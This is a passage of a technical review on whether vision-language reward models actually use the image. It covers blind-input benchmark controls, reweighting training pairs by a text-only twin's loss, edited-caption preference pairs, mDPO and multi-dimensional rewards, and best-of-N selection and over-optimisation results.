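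The difference between tasks is clearer on VL-RewardBench. Giving the five Tulu 2.5 merges the image raised their accuracy on hallucination tasks by 19 to 23 points, but changed their accuracy on reasoning tasks by between −4.1 and +2.2 points.

Merging is an unreliable way to get a good selector, though. One merge with Tulu 3 had the highest hallucination accuracy, 74.1%, but only 28.3% on TextVQA. Another reached 65.6% on hallucination and 56.9% on TextVQA. All the results also come from a single model family.

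### Questions that one input can answer

Benchmarks differ greatly in how many of their questions need the image. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026) measured this for 23 visual question answering benchmarks in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*. In separate tests, they replaced only the image, only the question, or both. The replacement image came from another question, so it was still a normal input, unlike a blank image. Their main results use the majority vote of three models, with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

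| Benchmark | Correct image and question | Wrong image | Wrong question | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 39% | 37% | 24% | 19% |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 77% | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 65% | 32% | 7% | 6% |
| MMBench, English (general) | 84% | 37% | 72% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 16% | 18% | 14% |
| ChartQA (charts) | 75% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| POPE (is an object present?) | 90% | 56% | 50% | 50% |

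On ScienceQA the models lost only two points when they received the wrong image. In one example, a model correctly answered how many layers the Earth has when shown a picture of a brain. On MMBench the models could often answer from the image and the answer options, without the question. Only four of the 23 benchmarks (MME, POPE, COCO and V*) mostly required both the image and the question. POPE does so by including questions with "yes" and "no" answers about the same images.

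Newer models show much the same pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B got 28% on GQA with the wrong image and 61% with the right one. Larger models are sometimes more accurate when relying on one input. On AI2D, accuracy with the wrong image rose from 56% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 64% for the largest.

Given these figures, a gain from best-of-N on ScienceQA or AI2D is weak evidence of grounding, because a selector could recognise many correct candidates from general knowledge. A gain on MMBench doesn't show that the selector relates the image to the question, so a test there also needs a control with the wrong question. The baseline for selection should be a randomly chosen candidate, since the model that wrote the candidates has already used the image. On TextVQA, Madaan and colleagues' models scored 0% with both inputs wrong, while a random candidate in Li, Lin and colleagues' experiment was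 right 48.2% of the time.

The MMMU-Pro figures also complicate Li, Lin and colleagues' explanation. Compared with having both inputs wrong, accuracy was 11 points higher with both correct but only 2 points higher when just the image was wrong. The questions therefore seem to need the image, but text-only selection can still work to some extent because the candidates already contain the generating model's interpretation of the image.

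Averages over a whole benchmark can hide large differences between question types. On COCO's questions about relative location, the models scored 88% with the right image and 54% with the wrong one, where chance was 32%. On its counting questions, their score fell from 74% to 4%, far below the 22% they got with both inputs wrong. They probably counted the objects in the wrong image, which would mean they relied heavily on the image.

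### Which disagreements need the image

The text alone is enough when the better candidate would stay better if we replaced the image with another that fits the same question.

| What the candidates disagree about | Example | Is the text enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Count | "At least 26 bananas" or "47 bananas" | No |
| Colour | "The light is red" or "The light is green" | No |
| Position | The cup is to the left or to the right of the laptop | No |
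| Value in a chart | Sales in 2019 were 40 or 60 | No |
| Absence of an object | A tray holds only fries, or hot dogs and fries | No |
| Calculation | Both read a radius of 6 and an angle of 60°, but one gives the sector's area as 6π and the other as 12π | Yes |
| General knowledge | The Earth has four layers or five | Usually |
| Following instructions | The user asks for one word and gets "Red" or a paragraph about the red light | Yes |
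| Clarity | Both state the same facts, but one contradicts itself along the way | Yes |
| Safety | One of two accurate descriptions adds an insult | Usually |

The banana and tray examples come from Li, Lin and colleagues, who picked them to illustrate their method. Tulu 3 gave "47 bananas" a score of 2.34 and the better answer 1.40. After merging, the better answer scored higher, 5.58 to 4.90. Tulu 2.5 scored the answer with the hot dogs higher, 1.21 to 0.57, and merging reversed that too.

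A text-only scorer will often be right about colour and position in ordinary scenes, but users have most reason to ask about unusual ones. Safety can also depend on the image. The answer "Yes, you can take two of these" may be fine if the photograph shows vitamin tablets but dangerous if it shows a prescription drug.

One set of candidates can contain several of these disagreements. For a chart question, a text-only scorer might correctly reject five of eight candidates for bad arithmetic. If the other three calculate correctly from different readings of the same bar, the scorer needs the chart to decide which one to return.

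## What makes a reward model use the image?

Training encourages a reward model to use the image when the wording of the answers doesn't reveal which one is marked as better. Developers can give more weight to training pairs that a text-only model gets wrong, or make new pairs in which a single visual fact determines which answer is better. The evidence is strongest for reweighting, which raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by about ten points without adding training data. Comparing images instead of answers and scoring several qualities separately have also improved some results, but it is less clear that these methods make the choice of answer depend on the image.

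### Giving more weight to pairs the text can't settle

Li, Wen and colleagues train two reward models side by side, starting from the same weights. The main model receives the image, and its text-only twin sees the same pairs without images. For each pair, the method multiplies the main model's Bradley-Terry loss by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{full}}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the twin's loss on that pair and $L_{\text{full}}$ is the main model's. Training treats $w$ as a fixed number at each step, so the main model can't reduce its loss by manipulating the weight. Developers discard the twin after training, so scoring an answer takes no longer than before.

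For example, two pairs might both be about photographs of street crossings. In the first, the answers differ only in the colour they give for the light, and the wording doesn't show which is better. The twin's loss is 1.0 and the main model's is 0.2, so the weight is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83. In the second, the worse answer goes off topic and the twin easily recognises it, so its loss is only 0.1. The main model's loss is again 0.2, so the weight is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The main model does equally well on both pairs, but the first counts 2.5 times as much.

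Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, which removes about a third of the errors. On familiar test data, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A small loss there makes sense, because the text cues work on familiar data and the new model relies on them less. The accuracy gap between pairs the twin gets right and pairs it gets wrong also shrank in all six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set.

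The average gain on unfamiliar data was 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 4-billion one and 10.4 for the 8-billion one. Larger models may have more visual ability that ordinary training leaves unused, though three sizes from one model family are too few to establish a trend.

Li, Wen and colleagues don't report how the retrained models perform when the image is missing or replaced. The image is the only input the main model has that the twin lacks, so it is the most likely source of the gain. But giving easy pairs less weight could also produce the gain by keeping the model from overlearning one dataset's cues, so that it relies on text cues that hold across more datasets.

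### The weight as a measure of what the image adds

Li, Wen and colleagues also give the weight an interpretation in terms of entropy. If both models were fully trained, the twin's average loss would approach $H(Y \mid T)$ and the main model's would approach $H(Y \mid T, V)$, the lowest losses possible without and with the image. Let $\rho$ be the share of $H(Y \mid T)$ that the image removes. Then $H(Y \mid T, V) = (1-\rho)\,H(Y \mid T)$, and

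$$w \approx \frac{H(Y \mid T)}{H(Y \mid T) + (1-\rho)\,H(Y \mid T)} = \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

The weight is 0.5 if the image adds nothing, 0.67 if it removes half of the remaining uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it.

This explains why the weight should rise with the value of the image, but it describes averages for ideal models, whereas training uses the losses on individual pairs. The off-topic answer above had a weight of 0.33, which would require $\rho = -1$. But $\rho$ can't be negative, because on average an image can't make the best prediction more uncertain. The weight fell below 0.5 because the main model did worse than its twin on that pair.

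### What reweighting does to mislabelled pairs

Mislabelled pairs are often among the twin's failures, so giving those failures more weight can amplify labelling errors. Li, Wen and colleagues don't discuss this risk, but their formula offers some protection because the main model's own loss is in the denominator. The losses below are invented.

| Pair | Twin's loss | Main model's loss | Weight |
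|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, image needed | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Correct label, wording is enough | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Wrong label, wording and image both favour the other answer | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| Wrong label, wording favours the marked answer but the image contradicts it | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Wrong label that only the main model has memorised | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The protection works best when the wording of an answer misled the annotator, for example when a judge model chose a detailed answer over an accurate one. If the main model reads the image well enough to score the rejected answer higher, the pair has almost no effect on training. The worst case is a wrong label that the main model has memorised and the twin hasn't, though training for a single pass over the data makes that less likely.

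Random label errors remain a problem. The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score difference has size $1-e^{-L}$, so a pair with a high loss contributes a large gradient even at a moderate weight. A hypothetical set of 100 pairs might contain 80 that can be judged from the wording alone (with both losses at 0.1), ten from the table's first row and ten from its third. In ordinary training, the ten mislabelled pairs would supply 49% of the summed gradient magnitude and the ten that need the image 10%. Reweighting lowers the first share to 43% and raises the second to 16%. The mislabelled pairs would still have more influence than the pairs that need the image, so correcting labels would remain worthwhile.

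### Changing one fact in a true caption

Developers can also make pairs that a model can only rank reliably by using the image. Li, Fan and colleagues take a caption that a person wrote and make one detail wrong, for example by changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The two captions still have the same author, length and style. Nobody has to label the pair, because the method assumes that the original is better.

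The recipe has four steps.

1. Take an image and its caption from PixMo, a public collection.
2. Create the rejected caption with a text-editing program. In a set of 15,000 pairs, 65% of the rejected captions had changed words for colour, number, size or position. Another 17% ended with part of a different caption, 10% had their sentences shuffled and some removed, and 8% were complete captions of other images.
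3. Run both captions, each with the image, through a vision-language model whose weights stay fixed, and average the hidden states of the caption's tokens at a chosen layer.
4. Train a linear head on these averages with the Bradley-Terry loss. In each batch of eight pairs, every true caption competes with all eight rejected ones.

The head for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model has only 2,048 weights, and the program can build 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

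The gains are largest on hallucination, the kind of error that the edits imitate. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model, which scored answers by the probability it assigned them, was right on 55.4% of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, and the trained head was right on 76.5%. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 63.1% on reasoning but fell from 45.9% to 42.5% on general questions. A head on the 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.4% on the whole benchmark and 81.0% on hallucination.

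The layer that the reward head reads also matters. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reading the hidden states six layers before the last, instead of at the last layer, raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 65.9% to 68.0%, and on its hallucination part from 70.0% to 77.4%. Image information can therefore be present in the network but harder for a linear head to use at the last layer, where most scalar reward models read it.

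A small head doesn't capture all of the underlying model's ability to judge. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 64.6% when prompted as a judge, while the head trained on its hidden states averaged 59.9%.

### Why captions borrowed from other images teach less

A simpler way to get a rejected caption is to take one from another image. In the ideal case, the scorer then learns the ratio of a caption's probability given this image to its overall probability, which reflects topic and not accuracy. Li, Fan and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each caption has a correct and an incorrect version.

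Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of captions for a crossing photograph are about the traffic light, compared with 1% of all captions, and that 90% of captions are correct whatever their topic. A correct caption about the light then has a probability of $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$ for this photograph and $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$ overall, a ratio of 60. An incorrect one has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.001, also a ratio of 60. The ideal scorer therefore gives both the same score.

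Now let the rejected caption be the other version of the original. If a share $\eta$ of the originals is correct and $\Delta$ is the correct version's lead in score, the average loss is

$$-\eta \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\eta)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = \eta$, or $\Delta = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.9$, the correct version scores about 2.2 higher. The model learns the right order from the edits as long as more than half of the original captions are correct.

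However, the example doesn't show that edits teach a model to look at the image, because it treats correctness as a property of the caption alone. The lead of 2.2 is therefore the same for every photograph, and a blind scorer could learn it. For captions about traffic lights, the correct version depends on the photograph. If half of the crossings show a red light and half a green one, each version makes up 0.5% of all captions. For a photograph of a red light, the ratios are then 0.54/0.005 = 108 for "red" and 0.06/0.005 = 12 for "green", so the ideal scorer would rank the correct caption higher even if it trained only on borrowed captions.

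The better argument against borrowed captions is that, in practice, they rarely test details such as the colour of a traffic light. Colour helps only when the borrowed caption is also about a traffic light and names the other colour, which here happens in about 0.5% of comparisons. A model that recognises only topics would already get more than 99% of comparisons right, so it would gain almost nothing from learning colours. The model actually trained on borrowed captions reached 99% on such pairs, with little benefit elsewhere. An edited caption, by contrast, differs from the original only in the disputed fact.

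A reward model can still detect some edited captions from their wording alone. If a program changes "brown horses" to "purple horses", a scorer that doesn't see the image can reject the caption as implausible. Edits force a model to use the image only if the replacement word is about as likely as the original across many pictures. Training a text-only version of the model on the same pairs would measure how often the edits meet this condition.

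Making the edits easier to spot didn't help much. The head ranked 82.0% of held-out pairs correctly with one edit per caption, and 99.6% with an average of 13.6 edits. But accuracy rose by only 0.8 points on Multimodal RewardBench and fell by 0.2 points on VL-RewardBench.

### Comparing the kinds of training pair

Li, Fan and colleagues compared different training pairs on the 2-billion-parameter model. Some runs trained only the head, while others also updated the language model.

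| Training pairs | Trained parts | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions borrowed from other images | Language model and head | 55.9% | – |
| Mixed edits of the same caption | Language model and head | 58.2% | – |
| One edit per caption | Head | 67.3% | 70.9% |
| Mixed edits and some borrowed captions | Head | 68.2% | 67.9% |
| RLAIF-V | Head | 57.7% | 66.0% |
| RLAIF-V | Language model and head | 68.6% | 73.5% |

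The first two rows compare borrowed captions with edits most directly, and most of the 2.3-point difference probably comes from length. On the benchmark's length-sensitive safety part, the model scored 22.4% with borrowed captions and 45.1% with edits. Judging by other models' results, that part makes up at least 6% of the benchmark, so it would account for at least 1.4 of the 2.3 points.

Repeating the comparison with generated images avoids the length problem. The head was trained to prefer a picture rendered from the right prompt. When the rejected pictures came from unrelated prompts, it agreed with 52.7% of the labels in a text-to-image test, slightly below the 53.2% it would get by always giving the more common label. When they came from the same prompt with one planted change, it agreed with 56.0%. This suggests that edited prompts work better than unrelated ones, but the benefit is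 small for a test of 1,000 pairs.

Training on edited captions beat training on RLAIF-V when only the head was trainable, but did not clearly beat it when RLAIF-V training could also change the language model. The RLAIF-V results on VL-RewardBench are inflated because 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with the RLAIF-V training data. On the other 921 pairs, training with one edit per caption gave 74.7%, compared with 72.7% for RLAIF-V with a trainable language model and 67.2% for RLAIF-V with only the head trainable. All the models trained on the same number of pairs, but the edited captions were more than twice as long, so the amount of training text was not equal.

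### The unwanted length effect

Keeping two captions the same length doesn't stop a model from learning to use length. Li, Fan and colleagues first found safety scores of 99.8% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 18.7% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When they repeated the training in a shorter setup with eight random seeds, the gap narrowed, but the smaller model still scored higher, with 96.7% to the larger model's 56.9%. The correlation with answer length was −0.57 for the smaller model's scores and +0.44 for the larger model's.

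The edits don't explain the difference. About a third of the rejected captions differed in length from the originals, and the rejected captions were about 5% shorter on average. This would push both models towards longer answers, yet the smaller one scores shorter answers higher.

The other comparisons in each batch are a better explanation. Eight true captions and eight rejected ones give 64 comparisons, but only eight pair a caption with its own edit. The remaining 56 compare captions of different images, whose lengths vary freely. Li, Fan and colleagues show that equal-length edits leave the head's preference for length to the other comparisons instead of setting it to zero. The result can also depend on how the underlying model represents length.

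Equal average lengths across the whole dataset aren't enough either. Suppose true captions are mostly short for indoor scenes and mostly long for outdoor ones, with the opposite pattern for false captions. True and false captions could have the same average length, but length and scene type together would still predict which caption is true.

In their simplified version of training, comparing each caption only with equal-length edits of itself would remove this source of length preference if the features measure length along a single direction and the penalty treats all directions alike. Their actual optimiser doesn't meet the second condition, so whether this works in practice needs to be tested.

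### Changing the image and keeping the answer

Some researchers have tried to make an answering model rely more on the image without training a separate reward model. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the answering model directly on preference pairs. DPO compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and uses the change in an answer's probability as its reward:

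$$r(v,q,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid v,q)}$$

An answer's reward is positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if it has become less probable. Training then puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy.

Both answers in a DPO pair belong to the same image, so a model can lower the loss by preferring certain wording, just as a scalar reward model can. In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The version trained without images did about as well or slightly better on MMHalBench, a hallucination benchmark that GPT-4 grades.

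Their method, mDPO, adds a term that keeps the better answer fixed and changes the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(v,q,a^{+}) - r(v',q,a^{+})\big)$$

Here $v$ is the original image and $v'$ is a damaged copy made by randomly cropping up to 20% of it. A third term, the anchor, pushes the model to make the better answer more probable than it was before training. Without it, DPO can widen the gap between the two answers by making both less probable.

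| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHalBench score, out of 6 | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO with the image term | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The image term helped more than the anchor. The largest gain on MMHalBench was for questions based on a false assumption about the picture, where the score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. But on AMBER, the model's descriptions covered 67.4% of the real objects, down from 74.1%, so part of the drop in hallucination may come from less complete descriptions.

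The choice of rejected image also mattered. With a random image, CHAIRs was 40.7% instead of 27.0%. Random images have a problem similar to that of borrowed captions, since a model can reject an unrelated picture by its topic alone.

A scalar reward model can lower the image term without using the image to choose between answers. If it adds the same amount to every answer's score for a given image and question, that amount cancels out of the ordinary loss but not out of the image term, which compares two different images. A reward model could add 5 to every answer's score whenever the image is intact. The image term would fall to about 0.007, but "The light is red" would still beat "The light is green" for every crossing. An answering model trained with DPO has less room to do this, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't make every answer more probable at once. Preventing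 this in a scalar reward model would require training on both answers with both images, where each image has a different correct answer.

### Later results on mDPO

A later comparison was much less favourable to mDPO. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on RLHF-V with several methods. Averaged over nine measures from five benchmarks, DPO improved on the untrained model by 21.1%, mDPO by 0.2% and their own method by 30.1%. On MMHalBench, the scores were 2.78 for the untrained model, 3.29 for DPO and 2.99 for mDPO.

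Their method ranks the original image above three others at once, chosen to differ from it in varied and informative ways. When they picked the three images at random instead, the average improvement was 22.2%, barely better than ordinary DPO. Adding more image comparisons therefore does little unless the images are well chosen.

These averages need some caution because they combine percentage changes on very different scales. DPO raised one measure of accuracy on HallusionBench from 12.3% to 22.6%, a relative rise of 84%, which alone accounts for about nine of DPO's 21 points. The comparison also comes from researchers with a competing method.

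mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench varies between studies. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that mDPO beat DPO by 2.39 to 2.14 on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Li, Wang and colleagues used different training data and the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found a smaller lead of 5.01 to 4.92. The benefit of the image term seems to depend on the preference data and the base model. These scores are for answers that the trained models wrote, so they don't measure how much the image term would improve a scalar reward model's pairwise accuracy.

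### Giving the scorer more to check against

A reward model may also fail to check an answer because the relevant fact is hard to extract from the image. In 2023, Sun, Shen and colleagues introduced an early remedy, Fact-RLHF, which supplies some of the facts as text by adding image captions to the reward model's input. If a caption states that the light is red, the reward model can reject the answer "The light is green" by comparing it with the caption.

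The obvious limit is that a caption covers only what its writer chose to mention. A caption about pedestrians doesn't help with the colour of the light, and a user's photograph usually comes without one. A vision-language model could write the caption, but it might repeat the mistakes in the candidates, especially if the same model wrote both. A written description also gave a text reward model little help on TextVQA in Li, Lin and colleagues' experiment. (BIRCH does something similar for judges by building a corrected reference from the candidates.)

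A newer approach gives the reward model a more detailed list of qualities to judge. *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VL-MDR, which scores 21 qualities, including object location, counting, geometry and harmful content.

1. From the image and the question, it predicts which qualities are relevant and keeps the three most relevant.
2. It gives these three qualities weights that add up to 1.
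3. From the hidden state at the end of the answer, it computes a score for each quality.
4. It converts each score to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid and takes the weighted average.

The result is still a single number, so best-of-N works as before. Scoring is about as fast as with Skywork-VL Reward, because the extra layers add only 0.25% to the underlying model's parameter count.

To separate the effects of the design, Chen and colleagues trained five versions on the same 200,000 pairs.

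| Version | VL-RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| One score | 64.6% |
| 21 scores, with labels only for the overall preference | 68.7% |
| 7 broader scores, with a label for each | 67.1% |
| 21 scores with a label for each, but no selection of relevant ones | 69.8% |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.8% |

The full design gained 6.3 points over a single score. Two thirds of that gain appeared without labels for the individual qualities, so the benefit comes largely from the structure rather than from teaching the model what each quality means. The best versions differ by about one point, which is within the uncertainty of a test with about 1,250 pairs.

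Accuracy can improve here without the model checking answers against the image. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for location and 0.2 for attributes, answer B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and none of these scores depends on the image. If one image leads the model to weight location at 0.7 and attributes at 0.3, A wins by 0.69 to 0.52. If another image reverses the weights, B wins by 0.68 to 0.41. The image changes which answer wins only by changing the weights, and the model never checks whether either answer is true.

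VL-MDR's results by category don't suggest unusually strong grounding. After training on the full dataset of 321,000 pairs, it scored 73.1% on VL-RewardBench, about the same as Skywork-VL Reward's 73.0%. It was more accurate than Skywork-VL Reward on general questions and reasoning but less accurate on hallucination (75.2% against 79.8%).

The training data could also favour text cues. Chen and colleagues collected 414,000 pairs from seven datasets and kept only those where three judge models all agreed with the original label. This probably removed many labelling errors. But if all three judges choose the more detailed answer when a short one is correct, the filter also removes some of the pairs that would best train a model to use the image. Reweighting the remaining data can't recover those pairs.

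One of the seven datasets, RLAIF-V, overlaps with VL-RewardBench, which could have raised VL-MDR's scores. Li, Fan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V were right on about 80% of the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had never seen the data. The overlap should affect the comparison between the five versions less, since they all trained on the same pairs. To find out whether separate scores make a reward model use the image, we would need to test the one-score and 21-score versions on pairs whose correct answer changes with the image.

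## Do reward models that use the image pick better answers?

Reward models that rely less on the wording seem to pick better answers, but few experiments test this directly. In the clearest one, Li, Wen and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with ones trained with extra weight on pairs that a text-only model gets wrong. The reweighted models picked better answers in all nine comparisons. Accuracy on preference benchmarks is a weaker guide to how well a reward model picks answers. Two reward models can have nearly the same benchmark score and behave differently. The reward model that most reduced hallucination in captions scored lower on VL-RewardBench than the one it replaced.

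### Choosing from 64 answers

InternVL2-8B wrote 64 answers to each question, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. GPT-4o then graded the picks on three benchmarks with free-form answers. MM-Vet covers skills such as recognising objects and reading text in images, LLaVA-Bench covers general helpfulness, and MMHal-V measures hallucination. (MMHal-V is MMHalBench with the image added to what the grader receives.)

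| Training data | Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback | Reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID | Reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V | Reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

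Selection with an ordinary reward model can be worse than no selection. The RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 to 39.9, and the POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 73.3 to 69.6. With reweighting, all nine scores were higher than without selection, though the POVID model raised the LLaVA-Bench score only to 73.8.

The choice of training data matters at least as much as the reweighting. The ordinary VLFeedback model beat the reweighted POVID and RLHF-V models in five of six comparisons.

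Some of the improvement from reweighting may come from text cues that hold more widely. If reweighting worked mainly by making the reward models check answers against the image, we might expect it to help most on MMHal-V, the hallucination test, but it helped more on LLaVA-Bench. Averaged over the three datasets, ordinary selection raised LLaVA-Bench by 1.1 points over no selection, and reweighted selection raised it by 6.1. On MMHal-V, ordinary selection already achieved 0.30 of the 0.43-point gain.

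GPT-4o is also an imperfect grader. Zou and colleagues found that it tends to prefer the more informative answer, so a reward model with the same bias could score well here for the wrong reason. The comparison with no selection also has a weakness, because the table has no row for a candidate picked at random from the 64. If the unselected answers came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, they could be better than a typical sample. A reward model that chose at random would then appear to make the answers worse. Neither problem explains why reweighted models beat ordinary ones, since both chose from the same candidates.

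The most direct evidence that the image itself improves selection still comes from the merged text reward model of Li, Lin and colleagues, which picked correct TextVQA answers far more often with the image than without it.

### Why more candidates can make the result worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the general problem for text models in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and optimised answers against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. This is over-optimisation, in which, past some point, a higher score from an imperfect reward model goes with a worse answer.

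A made-up example shows how it can happen in best-of-N. Suppose half of the candidates are correct, 48% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but contain something the reward model badly overrates, such as a long list of plausible objects. The reward model puts these 2% first, the correct answers second and the ordinary wrong answers last. The selected answer is correct when the N candidates include at least one correct answer and no overrated one, which has probability

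$$A_N = 0.98^N - 0.48^N$$

Accuracy is 50% at N = 1, peaks at 88% at N = 5, then falls to 72% at N = 16 and 27% at N = 64. If we pair a random correct candidate with a random wrong one, this reward model scores the correct one higher 96% of the time. A flaw too rare to matter on a benchmark of pairs can still determine which answer the reward model picks from 64.

The drops in the best-of-64 table could be over-optimisation, but a reward model that relies on a misleading cue can also make answers worse from N = 2 onwards, as in the earlier example of fluent wrong answers. We need results at several values of N to tell these cases apart. Li, Wen and colleagues report that their reweighted models improved more steadily as N grew and were more robust to over-optimisation.

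### Choosing from 16 captions

Li, Fan and colleagues ran more varied tests, with 16 candidates from Qwen3-VL-2B or Qwen3-VL-8B. They used two sets of 500 captioning prompts for photographs from the COCO collection, and 500 hard questions that Anthropic's Claude wrote about COCO photographs. They also used 500 questions each from MathVista (mathematics with figures) and MMMU (college-level problems).

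Their main reward models are the linear heads they trained on edited captions. The table gives CHAIRs, the share of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, averaged over the two prompt sets and the two caption-writing models.

| How the caption was chosen | Average CHAIRs |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 37.1% |
| Random candidate | 39.1% |
| 8B head trained on caption edits | 39.7% |
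| 2B head trained to prefer human to model captions | 42.3% |
| Oracle | 7.7% |

The oracle's results for the four tests range from 5.6% to 9.4%, so for more than 90% of the photographs, at least one of the 16 captions mentioned no absent object. The head trained on edits did no better on average than a random choice. It was 1.2 to 3.4 points worse than greedy decoding, though Li, Fan and colleagues describe the two as about level.

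To find out why, they added copies with planted errors to each set of captions. A language model made an average of 3.4 copies per set, each with a single error, and a text-editing program made four more. The scorers nearly always ranked an original above its own altered copy, but only by 0.3 to 1.1 times the standard deviation of scores within the set. The captions the scorers chose contained no less hallucination than before.

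A lead of that size is enough to separate a caption from an otherwise identical copy. Two real candidates also differ in length, style and choice of detail, which affect the score as well. For a rough calculation, suppose these effects are normally distributed and unrelated to accuracy. If one candidate contains an extra error that lowers its score by 0.3 standard deviations, the head will rank the pair correctly only 58% of the time, compared with 78% if the error lowers the score by 1.1 standard deviations. The head may well detect errors but give them too little weight to choose the better candidate reliably.

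The head trained to prefer human captions had learned to tell human writing from a model's. A model wrote all 16 candidates, so this ability could only make its selections worse.

Training on the model's own captions doesn't fix the problem by itself. Li, Fan and colleagues also trained a head to prefer a model's own caption to a copy with errors edited in, so the errors were still artificial. The captions it picked were no better than those from greedy decoding or a random choice.

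### Majority vote and answer likelihood on hard questions

For questions with a short answer, majority vote can pick an answer without a reward model. On MathVista and MMMU, majority vote was 1.4 to 3.8 points more accurate than the head trained on edits. The answer most candidates gave was usually right, and the head helped only when it was used to weight the votes.

On the questions written by Claude, by contrast, an average of 85% of Qwen3-VL-8B's candidates for each question gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong about a third of the time. Of the 500 questions, 241 ask about counts or positions. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answer, in percent.

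| Selector | 2B answers, all questions | 8B answers, all questions | 2B answers, counts and positions | 8B answers, counts and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 68.4 | 64.8 | 53.5 | 48.1 |
| Random candidate | 67.2 | 64.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 |
| Shortest candidate | 58.0 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 25.3 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 48.5 |
| Answer likelihood, 2B model | 71.4 | 76.0 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
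| 2B head | 74.2 | 77.6 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| 8B head | 76.2 | 74.0 | 62.2 | 61.0 |
| Oracle | 94.0 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 80.9 |

When the 8B model wrote the answers, the 2B head beat majority vote by 10.8 points and the 8B head beat it by 7.2. Answer likelihood, which picks the candidate that an untrained 2B model considers most probable, beat majority vote by 9.2 points. The 2B head's 1.6-point lead over answer likelihood could be due to chance. An outside scorer therefore helped a great deal on these questions, but there is little clear evidence that training it on caption edits helped further.

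When the 2B model wrote the answers, the differences between the heads, answer likelihood and majority vote were all within the noise.

The results for counts and positions are the best sign that these scorers use the image when they select. The 2B head raised accuracy on the 8B model's answers from 43.6% for a random candidate to 62.2%. A text-only scorer has very little basis for choosing between two candidates that differ only in a number. But common counts are more likely to be right than rare ones, so measuring the image's contribution would require the same test with the image removed or replaced. Li, Fan and colleagues' table does not include that control.

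Part of the gain may come from scoring answers with a different model from the one that wrote them, since a head built on the same model may share its mistakes. Across all 500 questions, the 8B head was better at picking among the 2B model's answers, and the 2B head was better at picking among the 8B model's. This explanation is only a guess based on a few small differences, and the pattern didn't hold for counts and positions, where the 2B head did slightly better for both models.

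### Three benchmarks of paired answers

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark of pairs, and three of these benchmarks matter here.

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) has 1,250 answer pairs. Of these, 749 test hallucination, 318 test reasoning and 183 cover general questions. The hallucination and general pairs come from existing datasets and were kept only if four small vision-language models all misjudged them. People then checked the labels. This filter made the benchmark hard. Google's Gemini models judged over 95% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, but the best of them scored 67.2% on the benchmark. Longer and shorter answers win about equally often, so choosing by length doesn't help.

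Besides the RLAIF-V pairs, the benchmark includes pairs from VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, which developers also use to train reward models. A reward model trained on one of these datasets could use text cues it learned in training to get some pairs right, even if it never saw those exact pairs.

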